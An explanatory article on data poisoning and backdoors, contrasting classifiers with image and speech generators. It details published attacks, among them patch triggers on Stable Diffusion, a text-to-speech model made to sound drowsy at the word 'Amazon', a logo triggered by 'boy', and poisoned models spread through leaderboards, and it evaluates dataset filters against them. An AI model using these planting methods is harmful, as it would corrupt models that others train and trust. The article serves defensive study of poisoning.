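# Why defences against data poisoning built for classifiers do not carry over to speech and image generators

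## What classifiers and generators learn from training data, and how poisoning changes it

Data poisoning means adding or altering examples in a model's training set so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the first known attack to 2006, when researchers misled a program that learns to recognise computer worms. Much later work builds on BadNets, which Gu and colleagues published in 2017. They put a small patch on some training images and changed the labels of those images to one they had chosen. The trained model then gave that label to any image with the patch.

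Researchers developed most defences against attacks of this kind, so these defences protect classifiers, which assign an input one label from a fixed list. A generator instead produces an image or a recording, usually from text. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of nine attacks on image generators and four defences, argues that classifier defences cannot be applied directly to generators.

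### Training examples come in pairs

For a classifier, the pair is an input and its label. Warden (2018), in *Speech Commands*, describes a typical set: 105,829 recordings, each a second long or less, of 2,618 people saying one of 35 words. In the standard test a model has to sort each clip into one of twelve categories, namely ten command words such as "yes", "left" and "stop", plus "unknown word" and "silence". What the model learns is a conditional distribution, p(label | input). For each clip it outputs twelve probabilities that add up to one. Training usually minimises

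$$-\log p_\theta(\text{label} \mid \text{input}),$$

which raises the probability of whatever label the training set gives. If somebody has labelled a clip of "stop" as "go", training raises the probability of "go" for that clip and for clips that resemble it.

For a generator, each training pair consists of a condition, such as a caption, transcript or reference voice, and the image or recording that goes with it, called the content. The generator learns p(content | condition), so the output is now the large object. A one-second Speech Commands clip has 16,000 samples of 16 bits each, or 256,000 bits in total. That allows 2^256,000 different recordings, a number with 77,064 digits, compared with twelve labels for the classifier.

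Nearly all of those recordings are hiss, and a well-trained generator gives them almost no probability. But the rest still include every voice, pace, mood and microphone with which a person might say "stop", and nobody can list those either. A defender can try the eleven wrong labels for a clip of "stop" one by one, but can't do the same for a generator that should say "stop", because there is no list of its wrong outputs and a great many different outputs are right.

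### How a diffusion model trains

Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image remains. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave the training recipe that later versions adapt:

1. Take an image $x_0$ from the training set.
2. Pick a step $t$ at random between 1 and 1,000.
3. Draw random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$, the same size as the image.
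4. Mix the two: $x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$.
5. Give the network the mixture and the step number, and have it predict the noise.
6. Adjust the network's weights to shrink the squared error of that prediction, and start again.

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as $t$ grows. With the settings that Ho and colleagues used, the weights in the mixture at step 500 are about 0.28 for the image and 0.96 for the noise. At step 1,000, the image's weight is about 0.006. Generation starts with pure noise and runs the steps backwards, subtracting a little of the predicted noise each time.

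That recipe has no condition in it. Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, write the loss for a generator that follows a caption $c$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x_0,\,c,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon \rVert^2\,\right]$$

The only change is that the network also receives the caption. The caption helps the network predict the noise by narrowing down which image probably lies underneath, and it helps most when the noise hides nearly all of the image. This is how the network learns to associate "dog" with pictures of dogs. But no term in the loss depends on whether the caption is true, so if the training set pairs "dog" with pictures of cats, the network reduces its error by learning that pairing.

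Newer image generators mostly use flow matching, a close relative of this method, according to *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026). The network usually predicts a velocity, which is the noise minus the clean image, instead of the noise itself. This change matters little for poisoning. *Learning Anisotropic Prediction Targets for Flow Models* (2026) converts predicted noise to velocity by subtracting the noisy mixture from it and dividing the result by the weight of the clean image in the mixture. Either way, the training target comes from the example and the random noise, so a planted example changes what the network is trained to predict.

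Pan and colleagues tested what an attacker can achieve with planted pairs alone. They trained Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, on photographs from ten classes. They added a small patch to some photographs of other things and captioned them "A photo of a garbage truck", until these made up 10% of the training set (the poisoning ratio). They then used the same caption to generate 1,000 images. In 54% of them, the patch appeared and the picture showed something other than a garbage truck. Another 19.4% showed a garbage truck with the patch on it, a combination that was not in the training set. Only 26.1% were normal.

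The ten classes are of similar size, so with 10% poison, about half of the training images with that caption had the patch. The 73.4% of outputs with the patch is well above half, but the increase is smaller than a comparison with 10% suggests. For other captions the model worked as usual. Its score on FID, a standard distance between generated and real images where lower is better, was 22.88 or 22.94 depending on the patch, compared with 22.91 for a model trained on clean data.

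In BadNets, a patch in the input makes the classifier choose the wrong label from its list. In this generator, a user types an ordinary caption and the patch appears in the generated picture, so a defender who screens inputs for patches will find none.

### How a text-to-speech system uses a transcript and a voice

Text-to-speech generators typically take two inputs. The text determines the words, and a short reference recording supplies the timbre, prosody, emotion and style (*CtrlSpeech*, 2026). *Confucius4-TTS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent system in enough detail to follow an example through it.

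They sort about 500,000 hours of speech by speaker and draw two different recordings of the same person. One serves as the reference, the other as the target. A network called a speaker encoder squeezes the reference into a single vector $e$, a sort of numerical summary of the voice. A separate codec turns the target into a sequence of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_N$, each standing for a small slice of speech. The main model then learns to predict the tokens one after another from the target's transcript $x$, the voice vector and the tokens so far, with the loss

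$$-\sum_{i} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x, e, y_{<i}).$$

A second network, trained by flow matching, turns the tokens into a spectrogram (a map of which frequencies are present at each moment), again using samples of the voice. A third network turns the spectrogram into sound.

This loss is formally the classifier's loss, with a fixed list of tokens in place of labels. I don't think this makes the classifier methods work here, though, because each token represents only a slice of sound. A hostile tone or a stranger's voice spreads over a long run of tokens, any one of which could occur in good speech, so no single token is "the wrong label".

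Each example in this system has a transcript, a reference and a target, which is more parts than a captioned image has, and an attacker could tamper with any of them. Wang and colleagues keep only clips for which the transcripts from several speech recognition systems differ by less than 2.5%. This filter checks the words but not the voice or the tone.

Systems differ in how they process the reference. Some, following a model called VALL-E, take the reference's transcript along with its audio and generate new speech as if the same person had kept talking. Others reduce the reference to one vector, as Confucius4-TTS does by default, or represent it as a longer sequence of tokens with no transcript. All of them can copy a voice that was not in the training set. According to *What Makes a Good Audio Prompt for Zero-Shot TTS?* (Turetzky and Adi, 2026), they need only a few seconds of audio.

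Turetzky and Adi also measured how much the output of unpoisoned models varies. They had four open systems read the same sentences with different reference clips and random seeds. For Qwen3-TTS, one of the four, with three-second clips, the choice of clip accounted for 26% of the variation in word errors on a given sentence, and the seed accounted for the rest. Two runs of an unpoisoned model with the same text and voice can therefore differ noticeably, so a tester has no single correct recording to compare against.

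### Backdoors, triggers and labels

A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a word, a sound, a patch or a noise pattern. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. *Backdoor Attacks on Speech Emotion Recognition via TTS-Generated Poisoning* (2026) describes a typical case. The attacker picks a small share of the training recordings, mixes a quiet synthetic sound into each, and changes their labels to one chosen emotion. A model trained on them should then report that emotion for any recording containing the sound, whatever the speaker's real mood. Poisoning can also work without a trigger, and attackers who target generators have a wider range of goals than causing a wrong label.

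The relabelled emotion recordings and the patched photographs with the garbage truck caption are both dirty-label poison, meaning that the label or caption plainly does not match the content. In clean-label poison, the label or caption looks right to a person, and the harm comes from the content. NIST defines the distinction by who controls the labels. A clean-label attacker can submit examples but cannot label them. For example, a malware database may accept files from anyone and use antivirus software to label them. NIST adds that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples than dirty-label backdoors do.

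For quality control of the Speech Commands dataset, Warden had a paid worker listen to each clip and type the word, then dropped every clip where the answer did not match the label. That check should catch a "stop" labelled "go", but it would probably miss a faint tone added to a correctly labelled "stop".

Researchers score a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the planted behaviour appears. For a speech classifier, *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models* (2026) defines it as the proportion of clips with the trigger that receive the target label, and pairs it with accuracy on clean clips, since an attacker wants both to be high. Computing this rate only requires comparing two labels. For a generator, a person or model has to judge whether an image or recording shows the planted property. Pan and colleagues trained a separate image classifier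 to sort their outputs, and Lin and colleagues used GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model, to judge most of theirs. A generator's attack success rate is therefore affected by errors in these judgements.

### Who trains the model

An attacker who can only contribute data cannot change the training code. In *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models*, the attacker knows nothing about the model's architecture or training and only uploads a few recordings to a crowdsourced dataset. The defender, who trains the model, can therefore filter the dataset, correct its labels, clean the files, train several models on separate parts of the data and combine their predictions by vote, and inspect the finished model.

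Some people poison data this way to protect themselves. They add faint perturbations to their own images or recordings before posting them, to stop others from training a model that copies their style or voice.

Other attackers supply a model they have already tampered with, which NIST calls model poisoning. The defender receives finished weights, with no training set to filter and no training run to change. The defender can only inspect the model, try to reconstruct the trigger, prune or retrain the weights on clean data, and screen what users type in. Suri, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models*, show how such a model might spread. They planted harmful behaviour in text-to-speech and text-to-image models, among others, while keeping them good enough to rank high on public leaderboards. They also counted downloads from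 Hugging Face, the main public repository, and found about 6 million of text-to-speech models and 27.5 million of text-to-image models in one month of 2025. Modified versions of other people's models made up roughly 6% and 14% of these downloads, respectively. NIST calls protection against poisoned models from suppliers a critical open problem.

Papers on image generators use the name "data poisoning" both for attacks that change only the training data and for attacks that also change the training process, which makes the two easy to confuse. Pan and colleagues compared five earlier attacks on diffusion models. All five changed the training objective as well as the data, and three also changed how the model samples its images. Someone who only posts pictures online can't change the objective or the sampling, so a defence's success rate against these five backdoors may not hold for poison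 that came in through the data alone.

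## Stating the attack: a wrong label or a wrong output

Before filtering a dataset or testing a model, a defender has to state what would count as success for the attacker. This is easy for a classifier. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) first tried their attack on a classifier of handwritten digits. The possible results fit in a table with ten rows for the true digit and ten columns for the digit the model reports. The ten cells on the diagonal are correct answers, and each of the other 90 is an error an attacker might want, such as reading a patched 7 as a 1. Some attackers want a whole column, meaning that every input with the trigger gets the same label. In an example from *Backdoor Attacks on Speech Emotion Recognition via TTS-Generated Poisoning*, that label is "angry", so the model labels a happy recording as angry if it contains the trigger sound.

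A defender who suspects a particular trigger can add it to some test inputs, run the model and fill in all 90 cells. Each cell holds an attack success rate, the share of inputs from that row's class that get that column's label. Every success for the attacker is also an error, so accuracy on these inputs drops. The backdoor stays hidden only while nobody tests with the trigger, which is how the models Gu and colleagues built could match the state of the art on a user's own validation data.

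### Five targets for an image generator

A generator's output is not one of a fixed set of labels, so Lin and colleagues group backdoors in image generators into five types by the change the attacker wants in the picture. The table below gives a result for each type. It lists two attacks for the replaced object, Rickrolling and EvilEdit, because they succeed in opposite ways.

| Target | What a prompt with the trigger produces | Attack success | Rest of the prompt kept |
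|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed image | The same picture every time | Squared error of 0.001 | Does not apply |
| Patch | The requested picture with a set pattern on it | 99.6% | 89.7% |
| Added object | A dog and a zebra instead of a dog | Examples only | Examples only |
| Replaced object (Rickrolling) | A cat instead of a dog | 96.8% | 5.5% |
| Replaced object (EvilEdit) | A cat instead of a dog | 61.1% | 85.3% |
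| Added style | The requested picture in black and white | 91.3% | 90.7% |

A fixed image is the easiest target to score, because the output only needs to be compared pixel by pixel with the attacker's picture. The other targets have no single reference picture, because the scene should still change with the prompt. For these, Lin and colleagues ask GPT-4o a yes-or-no question about each output, such as whether it is a black-and-white photo, and use the share of "yes" answers as the attack success rate. They also use CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture fits a text, to compare each output with the prompt rewritten to include the target.

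The last column of the table has no counterpart in classification, where the label is the whole output. GPT-4o lists everything in the prompt apart from the attacker's target, turns each item into a question and answers it from the picture. If the target is black and white and the prompt is "three black dogs", it would ask about the dogs and their number but not their colour. Rickrolling nearly always produces a cat, but by this measure it loses almost everything else in the prompt, which any user would notice. EvilEdit produces a cat less often, but its cats appear in the scene the user asked for.

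The attacker also wants the model to seem normal on prompts without the trigger, so those prompts need further measurements. Lin and colleagues check whether the picture matches the prompt, how much it differs from the one the clean model generates from the same starting noise, and how good the pictures are overall.

The rates also depend on which model scores the images. When Lin and colleagues scored EvilEdit with a standard image classifier instead of GPT-4o, its success rate fell from 61.1% to 37.1%. That classifier assigns each picture one label from a fixed, fine-grained list, and the labels often don't match what the attacker wanted.

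All of these scores require knowledge of the attack's target. *BlackMirror* (2026), a method for detecting backdoors in image generators, explicitly assumes access to the intended behaviour in its evaluation, which gives a vision-language model a question template for the type of target to establish which test pictures show the attack. The detector itself must work without that information, as must any defender.

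Lin's list of five types is also incomplete. In *Tuning Just Enough*, Chen, Jeong and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in Stable Diffusion 3 with four kinds of target: the whole prompt, an object, a style and an action. The action target changes how people or things in a scene interact, so a prompt for a girl feeding a horse might produce a girl riding one. A defender who screened only for Lin's five types would not check for this. However, Chen and colleagues tampered with the model's text encoders (the parts that turn a prompt into numbers), so their results don't show that planted data alone could produce the same effect.

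### The classifier attack on a diffusion model

Most attacks in Lin's benchmark rewrite the model's weights or its training objective, so their results reflect both a different kind of model and a different kind of attack from BadNets. Pan and colleagues changed only the model, since their garbage truck poison is BadNets with a caption in place of the label. One of their patches was a black-and-white square a tenth the size of the image, and the other was a Hello Kitty picture blended faintly over the whole photograph.

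The outputs can be sorted by whether they show the patch and whether they show a garbage truck. The classifier used to detect the patch was right 99.5% of the time. At a 10% poisoning rate, the outputs for the garbage truck caption divide as follows.

| | Patch | No patch |
|---|---|---|
| Something other than a garbage truck | 54% | 0.5% |
| A garbage truck | 19.4% | 26.1% |

This poison can succeed in one way against a classifier but in two ways against a diffusion model, which can draw the wrong object or reproduce the patch. Pan and colleagues produced each effect without the other. When they changed the captions but added no patch, the model drew the wrong objects, without patches. When they used a clean-label attack from the classifier literature, the patch appeared in the outputs but every picture still showed the right object. Such attacks also add noise computed to confuse a classifier,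 and this noise had little effect on the diffusion model.

Pan and colleagues consider the clean-label result "not strong enough to be regarded as classical 'poisoning'". Their standard comes from classification, where a picture with the right content is a correct answer. But an attacker who wants a logo in the picture succeeds fully when the picture has the right content plus the patch.

### Trigger amplification

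The outputs contain the patch more often than the training images with the same caption do, an effect that Pan and colleagues call trigger amplification. If $N_t$ images belong to the target class, $N_{nt}$ belong to other classes, and the attacker patches and recaptions a share $p$ of those others, then the patched share among images with the target caption is

$$p_t = \frac{p\,N_{nt}}{p\,N_{nt} + N_t}.$$

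With ten equal classes and $p$ = 10%, this is 0.9/1.9, or 47%. The next table compares $p_t$ with what the models generated for the ten-class set and for Caltech15, which has fifteen classes of 200 images each.

| Training set | Poisoning ratio | Patch in training images with the caption | Patch in outputs | Of these, wrong content | Of these, right content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten classes | 5% | 31% | 50.2% | 33.8% | 16.4% |
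| Ten classes | 10% | 47% | 73.4% | 54.0% | 19.4% |
| Caltech15 | 5% | 41% | 90.4% | 52.8% | 37.6% |
| Caltech15 | 10% | 58% | 94.0% | 69.6% | 24.4% |

The outputs contain the patch 1.5 to 2.2 times as often as the matching training images do. The effect grows with the guidance weight, which controls how strongly the model follows the caption. This makes sense if guidance exaggerates whatever distinguishes the images with one caption from the rest, since the patch is what distinguishes them here.

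The mix of outputs also changes with the amount of poison. At 1%, most of the patched pictures from the ten-class model still showed a garbage truck, but from about 5% upwards, most showed something else. A small amount of this poison therefore mainly makes the model add the patch, and only a larger amount makes it draw the wrong thing.

Image quality on the other captions is almost no help in detecting the attack. On Caltech15, the FID was 46.49 for a cleanly trained model and slightly better, at 44.26 or 45.35, for the poisoned ones. These scores are averages over everything except the poisoned caption.

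Chen and Zhu (2026) found in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers* that an average of this kind can hide damage to particular prompts. They planted a backdoor for black-and-white pictures in the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4. Afterwards the prompt "a black and white photo of a cat" produced a colour picture, even though it contained no trigger. On average, the encodings of prompts that named the target style had shifted 9.4 times as far as those of neutral prompts. Chen and Zhu tampered with the encoder directly in this test, but they saw the same pattern after training a model on 100 mislabelled pet photographs. A defender who has a particular target in mind should therefore test ordinary prompts close to it, because a general quality score covers very few of them.

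### Using amplification to detect poison

Pan and colleagues also used amplification to check the dataset for poison. They trained a diffusion model on the suspect data, generated as many images as the training set contained, and ran three existing poison detectors on those images instead of the originals. They measured AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random poisoned image as more suspicious than a random clean one (0.5 is chance). Using the generated images raised AUROC in all 54 comparisons, across three detectors, three datasets, two patches and three poisoning ratios.

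The gains were largest where detection had been poor. For the faint Hello Kitty pattern at 10% poison in the ten-class set, the score of the detector STRIP rose from 0.859 to 0.971, and that of another detector, Cognitive Distillation, rose from 0.584 to 0.723. For the square patch at 1%, Cognitive Distillation scored 0.966 on the originals and gained only 0.006.

This helps a defender less than one would expect from the numbers. The detectors rely on a classifier that Pan and colleagues trained on the same poisoned classes, so the method needs a dataset in which every caption amounts to a class name. It also flags generated pictures, so the defender learns that the dataset contains poison and what the patch looks like, but not which training pairs to delete. Each training run took about 24 hours on four graphics processors.

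The generated pictures can also protect classifiers in another way. At 1% poison, a classifier trained on the original ten-class data gave the attacker's label to 87.1% of patched images. Training on the diffusion model's pictures instead reduced this to 0.65%, but also lowered accuracy on clean images from 99.4% to 96.9%. At this ratio, most of the generated pictures with a patch show the right object, so the classifier trains on patched examples with correct labels. At 5% poison, most show the wrong object, and the attack still succeeded 55.6% of the time.

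These results all come from captions of the form "A photo of a garbage truck". When Lin and colleagues retested the attack with longer, more realistic descriptions, it succeeded in only 34.1% of cases, and they conclude that BadNets-style poison is less effective in practice. That conclusion may not hold, because the retested model had lost most of its general ability. It had an FID of 105, and on prompts with no attack in them it got only 19.5% of the requested details right, compared with 84.5% for a model with a different patch backdoor. Its failure to reproduce the patch is therefore weak evidence of what the same poison would do to a model that had learned long captions well.

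### A voice that turns drowsy at a brand name

In speech, the attacker's target can be a tone of voice. Suri and colleagues fine-tuned StyleTTS 2, an open text-to-speech model, to sound slow and sleepy whenever the text contains "Amazon". They made the training recordings with another speech generator, instructing it to sound tired in sentences with the brand name and neutral in all others. They picked a speaker at random for each sentence so that the model would associate the tone with the word and not with a particular voice. The poison is clean-label because the transcripts match the recordings.

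They scored the attack by a measurable property of the recording, its length. They wrote 200 sentences with a gap for a brand and filled each gap with Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Spotify in turn. The model then read every version in ten voices. This gave 10,000 clips, or 2,000 groups of five clips that differed only in the brand. The attack succeeded in a group if the Amazon clip was the longest.

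If the brand made no difference, that would happen in 20% of groups. The original model's rate was 16.9%, slightly below chance, perhaps because the names take different lengths of time to say. After fine-tuning, the rate was 98.7%, or about 1,974 of the 2,000 groups.

Comparing clips within a group is a good design because it rules out the sentence and the voice as explanations. However, it counts a clip that is a hundredth of a second longer the same as one at half speed, and length is only a stand-in for drowsiness. Another test suggests that the slowdown was large. Suri and colleagues compared the poisoned model with twelve other systems, including the original StyleTTS 2, on sentences that contained "Amazon". For each sentence, they used the shortest of the poisoned model's ten readings as a threshold. No clip from the other systems exceeded this threshold in 1,000 random pairings. When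 they ran the same test with the model before poisoning, 59.4% of the other systems' clips exceeded the threshold.

The model lost little quality. It dropped from 15th to 20th place on TTSDS, a benchmark for synthetic speech, though a rank doesn't show how far its score fell.

When a user types a sentence about Amazon, the speech generator still speaks every word of it, but in a drowsy voice. A speech recognition test that counts word errors would probably find nothing wrong, although Suri and colleagues report no word error rate to confirm this. An attack on the emotion classifier succeeds when a happy recording is labelled "angry", and anyone who listens can tell that the label is false, whereas a drowsy reading of the right text contains nothing false to detect.

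### A logo for the word "boy"

Suri and colleagues ran a matching experiment on Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator. The trigger was the ordinary word "boy", and the target was a Nike logo on the boy's clothes. They fine-tuned the model on 200 normal pictures and 300 planted ones, whose captions mentioned a boy but not the logo. They generated 20 pictures for each of 100 new prompts and used GPT-4o to check for the logo. The logo appeared in 0.9% of pictures before fine-tuning and in 96.9% afterwards.

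Poison made up 60% of this training set, compared with 10% in the garbage truck experiment. The result therefore shows how completely a model can learn such a behaviour, but not how little poison an outsider would need to add to a large dataset.

On 5,000 images from a standard captioned set, the average CLIP score, which measures how well the pictures fit their captions, rose slightly, from 0.3103 to 0.3118. The FID got noticeably worse, from 29.72 to 36.59, but the eleven unpoisoned models in the comparison ranged from 29.32 to 40.11, so a user who saw only the poisoned model's score would have no reason to suspect poisoning. Some of the damage may come from fine-tuning on only 500 pictures. Suri and colleagues give no figure for a model fine-tuned on normal pictures alone, which would have shown whether it did.

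The CLIP score covers general captions, perhaps few of which mention a boy. An earlier study of the same kind of attack, *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models* (Naseh, Roh and colleagues, 2024), tested prompts that do contain the trigger. It used pairs of ordinary words as triggers and planted features that the prompt leaves open. For example, a prompt about a president writing a letter gives a bald president in a red tie. The table shows how often the planted feature appeared in pictures from Stable Diffusion XL when the prompt contained both words, along with the CLIP score for those pictures (on a scale a hundred times larger).

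| Trigger words | Planted feature | Clean model | Poisoned model | CLIP score, clean | CLIP score, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "president", "writing" | Bald, with a red tie | 12.0% | 64.6% | 19.8 | 19.7 |
| "Chinese", "eating" | An old person | 43.9% | 68.8% | 19.3 | 19.2 |
| "professor", "cinematic" | A woman | 8.6% | 68.5% | 21.3 | 21.2 |

The fit between picture and prompt barely changes, even though every one of these prompts triggers the backdoor. With BadNets, a tester who adds the trigger to the test inputs sees accuracy collapse. With a planted tone, logo or red tie, the accuracy check passes even if every prompt contains the trigger, because the output is still a correct answer to the prompt. Some of Lin's target types do fail the check, such as a cat in place of a dog or a fixed image.

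### Counting how often a feature appears

The table also shows that a single picture cannot prove an attack. An unpoisoned model already draws an old person in 43.9% of the pictures of a Chinese person eating, and the attack raises that rate to 68.8%. Naseh and colleagues summarise their increases as four- to eightfold, which fits the president and the professor, but here the factor is only 1.6. A defender who looked only at the poisoned model's rate could easily mistake a tendency of the original model for an attack, or the reverse.

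A usable description of an output-space attack therefore needs a base rate as well as a property and a set of prompts. Suri and colleagues give one in both of their experiments (16.9% for the longest clip, 0.9% for the logo). The prompts can be less exact, because part of the trigger is enough to have some effect. Naseh and colleagues' poisoned model drew a female professor 48.8% of the time on average when the prompt contained only one of the two trigger words, compared with 15.3% for the clean model, so a defender who had guessed only one of the words would still see the difference.

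Some attacks have no trigger to guess. *Silent Branding Attack* (2025) describes an attacker who blends a logo into objects in a collection of high-quality images, then shares the collection with people who train their own models. Those models then put the logo on objects such as backpacks, whatever the user types. Comparing images generated with and without a suspected trigger is useless, because the logo can appear in both. The defender has to know which logo to count and compare the model with one that was not trained on the collection.

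## How filters find poison in a labelled dataset

A defender who trains the model can search the dataset for poison, delete what looks suspicious and train on the rest. A filter's recall is the share of poisoned examples it flags, its precision is the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, and its false positive rate is the share of clean examples it flags. The final test is the attack success rate of a model trained on the remaining data.

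*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) points out that no filter can work without some assumption about how poison differs from clean data. A common assumption is that poisoned and clean examples lie apart in feature space. A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called features or activations, on the way to its answer, and these numbers are the input's coordinates in that space. Labels make the search much easier, because the defender can compare a suspicious example with others that have the same label.

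### Activation clustering

A backdoored classifier can give two examples the same label for different reasons. In one experiment by Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, the poison consisted of stop signs with a sticky note on them, labelled "speed limit". The trained network recognises a real speed limit sign by its appearance and a poisoned stop sign by the note. Activation clustering looks for this difference inside the network:

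1. Train a classifier on the suspect data, using the labels as they are.
2. Run every training example through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Sort the activations by label and compress each class to about ten dimensions.
4. Split each class into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups points around a chosen number of centres.
5. Decide whether either cluster is poison.

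The last step is necessary because k-means returns two clusters even for a clean class. The check that takes the least computation compares the sizes of the clusters. When 15% of a class was poisoned, it typically split 85/15, while clean classes split between 50/50 and 70/30. Another check measures how well two clusters fit the data and, if the fit is good, treats the smaller one as poison. Both checks assume that less than half of the class is poisoned.

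Chen and colleagues got the best results from a slower check, which trains a new classifier without the suspect cluster and then uses it to label that cluster. The new classifier usually gives clean examples the label they already had and poisoned examples the label of the class they came from. When the poison was nines labelled as zeros, it classified 90% of the excluded images as nines and 1% as zeros.

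On handwritten digits with 10% poison, clustering the activations sorted 99.97% of examples correctly, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. Activation clustering made no mistakes on road signs or film reviews. The method needs labels to train the classifier, to group the activations and, in the slower check, to judge the suspect cluster.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also train a classifier on the suspect data and sort its activations by label. Instead of splitting each class, they score every example in it. Let $R(x_i)$ be the activations for example $i$ and $\hat R$ their average over the class. The method finds the direction $v$ along which the class varies most (the top singular vector of the centred activations) and computes

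$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \hat R)\cdot v\big)^2.$$

The defender sets $\varepsilon$, the largest share of poison expected in a class, then deletes the highest-scoring fraction $1.5\varepsilon$ of examples from every class and retrains the model. With $\varepsilon$ = 10%, this removes 15% of each class, including classes with no poison.

The method works because a group of poisoned examples increases the variation within a class mostly in one direction. Adding poisoned pictures of cars to a "cat" class raised its largest singular value from 1,017 to 1,884, but the next largest only from 892 to 1,031.

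Tran and colleagues prove that the poison separates from the clean data if the poisoned fraction, $\varepsilon$, is below one half and the squared distance between the two groups' averages is at least $6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$. The term $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on the variance within either group in any direction. The averages must be at least 7.7σ apart at 10% poison and 11σ apart at 5%, so the condition is harder to meet when there is less poison.

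The poison should be a minority of the class, because a majority would make the clean examples look like the outliers. If the group averages lie a distance $\Delta$ apart along $v$, the class average lies $\varepsilon\Delta$ from the clean group and $(1-\varepsilon)\Delta$ from the poison. Each group average's score is its squared distance from the class average. At 10% poison, the scores are $0.01\Delta^2$ for clean data and $0.81\Delta^2$ for poison. At 60%, they are $0.36\Delta^2$ for clean data and $0.16\Delta^2$ for poison.

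The tests used CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes, with triggers as small as one pixel. In one test, 500 poisoned pictures were added to the 5,000 in the "bird" class. The filter missed seven of them, and the attack's success rate fell from 89.8% to 1.5%, compared with 1.2% for a model trained on clean data.

### Majority filtering

A defender can also look for dirty-label poison by comparing each example's label with the labels of similar examples. Deep k-NN flags an example if its label differs from the most common label among its nearest neighbours. Majority filtering groups the examples into clusters without using their labels, then discards every example whose label differs from the most common one in its cluster.

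If the features also come from a network trained without labels, the filter doesn't use the labels until the vote. But the vote needs labels that repeat, and captions seldom repeat word for word, so in a set of captioned images there would be few matching captions to count.

### A quiet clap in the Speech Commands data

Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues (2026) compared all three methods on speech in *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense Against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification*. They presented the work at a speech recognition workshop in 2023 and released the preprint in June 2026.

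The experiment used the twelve-class version of Warden's dataset, which has 85,511 training clips. Of these, 53,534 are in the "unknown word" class, which covers 25 words. The attacker takes 5,407 clips from that class, about a tenth of it, adds a clap at 10% volume to the start of each and changes the label to "left". A classifier trained on the poisoned dataset labels 407 of 408 unknown-word test clips as "left" when they contain the clap, an attack success rate of 99.75%.

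The majority filter starts with DINO, which trains a network without labels. Two copies of the network, called student and teacher, receive differently distorted versions of the same clip, and the student learns to match the teacher's output. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. K-means then sorts the clips into 1,000 clusters of about 86 clips each, and the filter discards every clip whose label is in the minority within its cluster.

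The filter then makes a second pass using the labels that remain after the first. Linear discriminant analysis, a standard statistical method, finds the directions that best separate the remaining classes. Next, the filter projects the whole original dataset onto those directions, clusters it again and repeats the vote.

| Filter | Attack success | Accuracy | Poison removed | Clean data removed |
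|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.75% | 86.91% | 0% | 0% |
| Random 30% | 99.51% | 86.03% | 29.78% | 30.04% |
| Activation clustering | 99.26% | 85.28% | 4.23% | 24.39% |
| Spectral signatures | 99.51% | 70.84% | 70.27% | 43.29% |
| Majority filter, one pass | 1.72% | 93.64% | 99.57% | 7.42% |
| Majority filter, two passes | 0.25% | 91.37% | 99.72% | 5.50% |
| Perfect filter | 0.25% | 94.89% | 100% | 0% |

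The two-pass filter leaves about 15 poisoned clips, and the attack then works on one test clip out of 408, the same as after perfect filtering. The filter also removes about 4,400 clean clips, so its precision is only about 55%. Most of this loss is unrelated to the attack. On a dataset with no poison, the filter removed 5.45% of the clips, and accuracy fell from 94.56% to 93.76%.

Random deletion doesn't help because it leaves about 3,800 poisoned clips, which make up the same share of the "left" class as before. Thebaud and colleagues found that a few dozen poisoned clips are enough to sharply raise the attack's success rate. A filter against this attack must therefore catch very close to 100% of the poisoned clips.

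### Why the older filters failed on a classifier

Activation clustering and spectral signatures failed here even though they had every advantage they would lose with a generator: the model was a classifier, its output was one of twelve labels, and the poisoned examples had the wrong label. Generation therefore can't be the cause of their failure.

Thebaud and colleagues suggest that the type of trigger is partly to blame. A patch replaces some pixels of an image, whereas a clap is mixed into the speech, and a quiet clap may barely change the activations. Subtle triggers can defeat activation clustering on images too. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that activation clustering does not separate the poison well when the trigger is a single pixel in CIFAR-10 pictures, although spectral signatures coped with triggers of that size.

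The amount of poison is another likely cause, which Thebaud and colleagues also mention. The dataset has only 3,577 genuine clips of "left", so poison makes up 60% of the clips with that label. A filter that discards the smaller cluster in such a class would delete clean clips and keep the poison. This would fit the activation clustering result, where the filter removed clean clips at almost six times the rate of poisoned ones.

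Spectral signatures seems to have failed because it removed too few of the clips labelled "left". It removed 45% of the dataset, as the $1.5\varepsilon$ rule prescribes for $\varepsilon$ = 30%. If it removed 45% of every class, it could remove at most 4,043 of the 8,984 clips labelled "left", and it did remove about 3,800 poisoned ones. Its scores therefore probably identified the poison fairly well even though most clips with that label were poisoned, perhaps because the poisoned clips contain many different words and vary more than genuine clips of "left". But about 1,600 poisoned clips remained, far more than the attack needs.

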